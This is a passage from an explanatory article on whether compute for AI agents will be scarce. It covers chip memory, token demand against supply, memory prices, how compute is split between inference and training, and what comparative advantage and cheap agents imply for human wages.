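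Memory probably explains much of the difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 0.8 terabytes at 4 bits each. An eight-chip H200 server has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, which leaves little for the agents' caches, while a GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by FLOP per second. Moving from servers with little spare memory to racks with plenty is a gain chipmakers can't repeat every year, and Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow.

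### Whether demand is growing faster

Demand for tokens appears to be growing about tenfold a year, based on figures Epoch AI cites for the number of tokens processed both at Google and across all providers. The worldwide total had reached about 5 billion tokens a second, including input tokens, so the chips in the May model could have handled all of it if the requests were short or medium-length.

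Epoch AI also estimated how many output tokens programmers would use if they worked like those at the most AI-intensive companies. About 30 million people write software for a living, and 47% of developers used AI daily in mid-2025. Meta's staff each averaged about 1 million output tokens a day. Some Apple engineers could spend up to $300 a day on AI, enough to buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. At those rates, programmers alone would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The world's chips could supply 500 million a second if they were running 128,000-token requests.

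For medium-length requests, the shortage would take longer to arrive. Suppose demand is 1 billion output tokens a second and the chips can supply 6 billion. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, demand catches up with supply after 20 months. If supply instead grows 4.6-fold a year, that takes 28 months.

The tenfold figure is weaker evidence of a shortage than it seems, because it counts only the tokens companies served, which can't exceed supply. Providers must have gotten more tokens from each chip by using smaller models, better software, or cached input, which takes little computation to reread. Demand would also have grown more slowly if prices hadn't fallen.

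Prices and rationing are better evidence. Anthropic has reduced quotas at peak hours and encouraged users to work at other times. Its accounts show that it also pays extra for compute at short notice. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, forecast that sales of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, would rise by 303% in 2026 to $618.7 billion. Manufacturers can't quadruple their output in a year, so most of that increase must come from higher prices. TrendForce expected prices to keep rising through 2027.

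In an interview published by Goldman Sachs, an analyst expects the memory shortage to continue for another 12 months or longer but thinks chipmakers could catch up in two years. A chip factory takes about three years to build, so companies order capacity long before they know how much they will need. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns that the shortage could be followed by overcapacity.

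Li and Bye's revenue calculation shows how large a glut could be. If only a fifth of the new compute served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue grew fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Customers would have to buy much more than the trend suggests, or the price of running an agent would have to fall. A fall in price is more likely, since prices have been dropping by about half every quarter.

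Compute for frontier agents will probably be scarce in 2027, but there is little evidence about the years after that. A shortage could also end for some uses and continue for others, because the chips that could run 33 million demanding agents could instead run well over a billion that need little compute.

### Who gets the compute when it is scarce

When customers want more compute than is available, its price rises until some of them give up or switch to a cheaper model. Suppose only one chip is available, and an hour on it costs $2. A law firm would gain $40 from that hour and a student would gain $3, so both want it at that price. If the law firm bids $4, the student drops out, and the chip does the more valuable work, at least as measured by what people can pay.

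Epoch AI expects that in a shortage, programmers and others who gain most from the newest capabilities would pay high prices for the largest models, while everyday users would move to smaller ones. Those users wouldn't necessarily get worse answers than they do now, because small models match what large ones could do about a year earlier. But people would still do the tasks that only the best model can do if those tasks were worth less than the new price of using it.

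The leading developers can avoid some of the shortage by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their share doubled in a year while world capacity grew 3.4-fold, their compute would grow nearly sevenfold. As with the largest training runs, their share can't keep growing like this for long, and Epoch AI warns that model progress and sales growth could slow when it stops.

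### Inference set against training

Developers also have to divide their compute between running today's models and building better ones. According to Epoch AI's 2025 figures, OpenAI used 56% of its compute for training and experiments. Moving all of that to inference would have raised its estimated 7 million AI workers to about 16 million.

A single large training run also uses chips that could otherwise run AI workers. On the assumptions behind the 7 million figure, a supercomputer with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the size of Colossus 2, could run about 22 million AI workers. If it is used for a 100-day training run, it can't run those workers during that time.

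Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the new model improves later inference. If a developer uses 10% of its compute for training, the new model must make the other 90% at least 11% more valuable to make up for the compute used. If training and experiments take 56%, the remaining compute must become nearly 2.3 times as valuable. This may be a reasonable target when the cost of a given result falls manyfold each year and one year's research can improve inference for several years. But a shortage raises the price of the inference a developer gives up, so a company that needs revenue now has more reason to postpone training.

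In AI 2027's forecast from April 2025, the leading developer would use most of its compute for its own research by late 2027. About 35% would go to experiments, 20% to generating training data, and only 6% to running roughly a million AI researchers at 50 times human thinking speed. Training runs and customers would share most of the rest. The forecast's figure of 40 million H100-equivalents for total world compute at the end of 2026 agrees with current estimates, but the split depends on the assumption that AI can take over research that quickly.

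That plan would leave less compute for automating other work, but even a small part of a developer's compute would make a large difference to research. Epoch AI estimates that frontier developers together employed around 10,000 people in 2025. A tenth of OpenAI's 7 million AI workers would have outnumbered them 70 to one on any research tasks AI could do.

### Comparative advantage

Scarce compute could leave work for people even if AI becomes better than they are at everything. The economist and blogger Noah Smith argues this in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), using the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that a producer should concentrate on what it does best relative to its other options and leave the rest to others, even if it could do that better too.

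Suppose an hour of compute can produce $300 worth of drug research or $60 worth of bookkeeping, and a person can produce $30 worth of bookkeeping an hour but no drug research. Although the compute produces twice as much bookkeeping per hour as the person, using it that way gives up $300 of research to gain $60 of bookkeeping. As long as there is enough research to occupy the chips, companies do better to use them for research and hire the person for bookkeeping.

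Smith's argument depends on compute being scarce in a way that human time is not. The owner of a chip can use it for bookkeeping or for drug research, but a person can't switch from one to the other as quickly as a data centre can. If there were enough compute for every valuable use, the argument would no longer give a reason to expect people to keep their jobs.

Chip production is growing several-fold a year, so compute will stay scarce only if valuable new uses for it grow just as fast. Research could provide many of these uses. Smith acknowledges that AI and people might compete for the same resources, especially energy. People could then have a comparative advantage in some work and still struggle to afford what they need.

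### What people would be paid

Comparative advantage implies that people can find useful work, but it doesn't determine how much they would earn. In the example, suppose chips become so common that the best alternative use for an hour of compute is worth only $20. Half an hour of compute does an hour of the bookkeeper's work, so an employer can replace the bookkeeper for $10 an hour. The bookkeeper can keep the job only by accepting $10 an hour or less, down from as much as $30.

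Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, builds a model of the whole economy around this limit in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). It assumes that AI can eventually do all economically valuable work, given enough compute. As compute grows, the economy automates every kind of work that would otherwise hold back growth. People may keep some work that growth doesn't depend on. Their wages settle at

compute needed to do the person's work × value of that compute in its best other use

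Total output then grows with the supply of compute. Wages no longer grow with output, so labour's share of national income falls towards zero and most of the gains go to the owners of compute.

At current costs, this limit on wages could be very low. A gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year and holds about half a million chips, so each chip costs its owner about $2 an hour. If each chip runs one to five frontier agents, an agent costs between 40 cents and $2 an hour. If an agent could do everything a person does at the same speed, the person's hourly wage could not stay above that cost for long. If the agent needed ten hours for each hour of human work, the limit would be $4 to $20 an hour.

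A shortage of compute would raise these figures. At the rental prices in the section on supercomputers, compute earns nearly three times what it costs the owner. But for a person to earn $50 an hour while competing with an agent that works as fast as they do, the price of compute would have to reach 25 to 125 times its cost. Prices that high would give chipmakers a strong reason to expand production, which would lower both the price of compute and the wage.

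This limit applies only where AI can replace all of someone's work. As long as a job includes tasks AI can't do, cheap AI can raise the worker's pay by making those tasks more valuable. A lawyer who can review five AI-drafted contracts in the time it used to take to write one may earn more if clients want five times as many contracts and no model can do the review.
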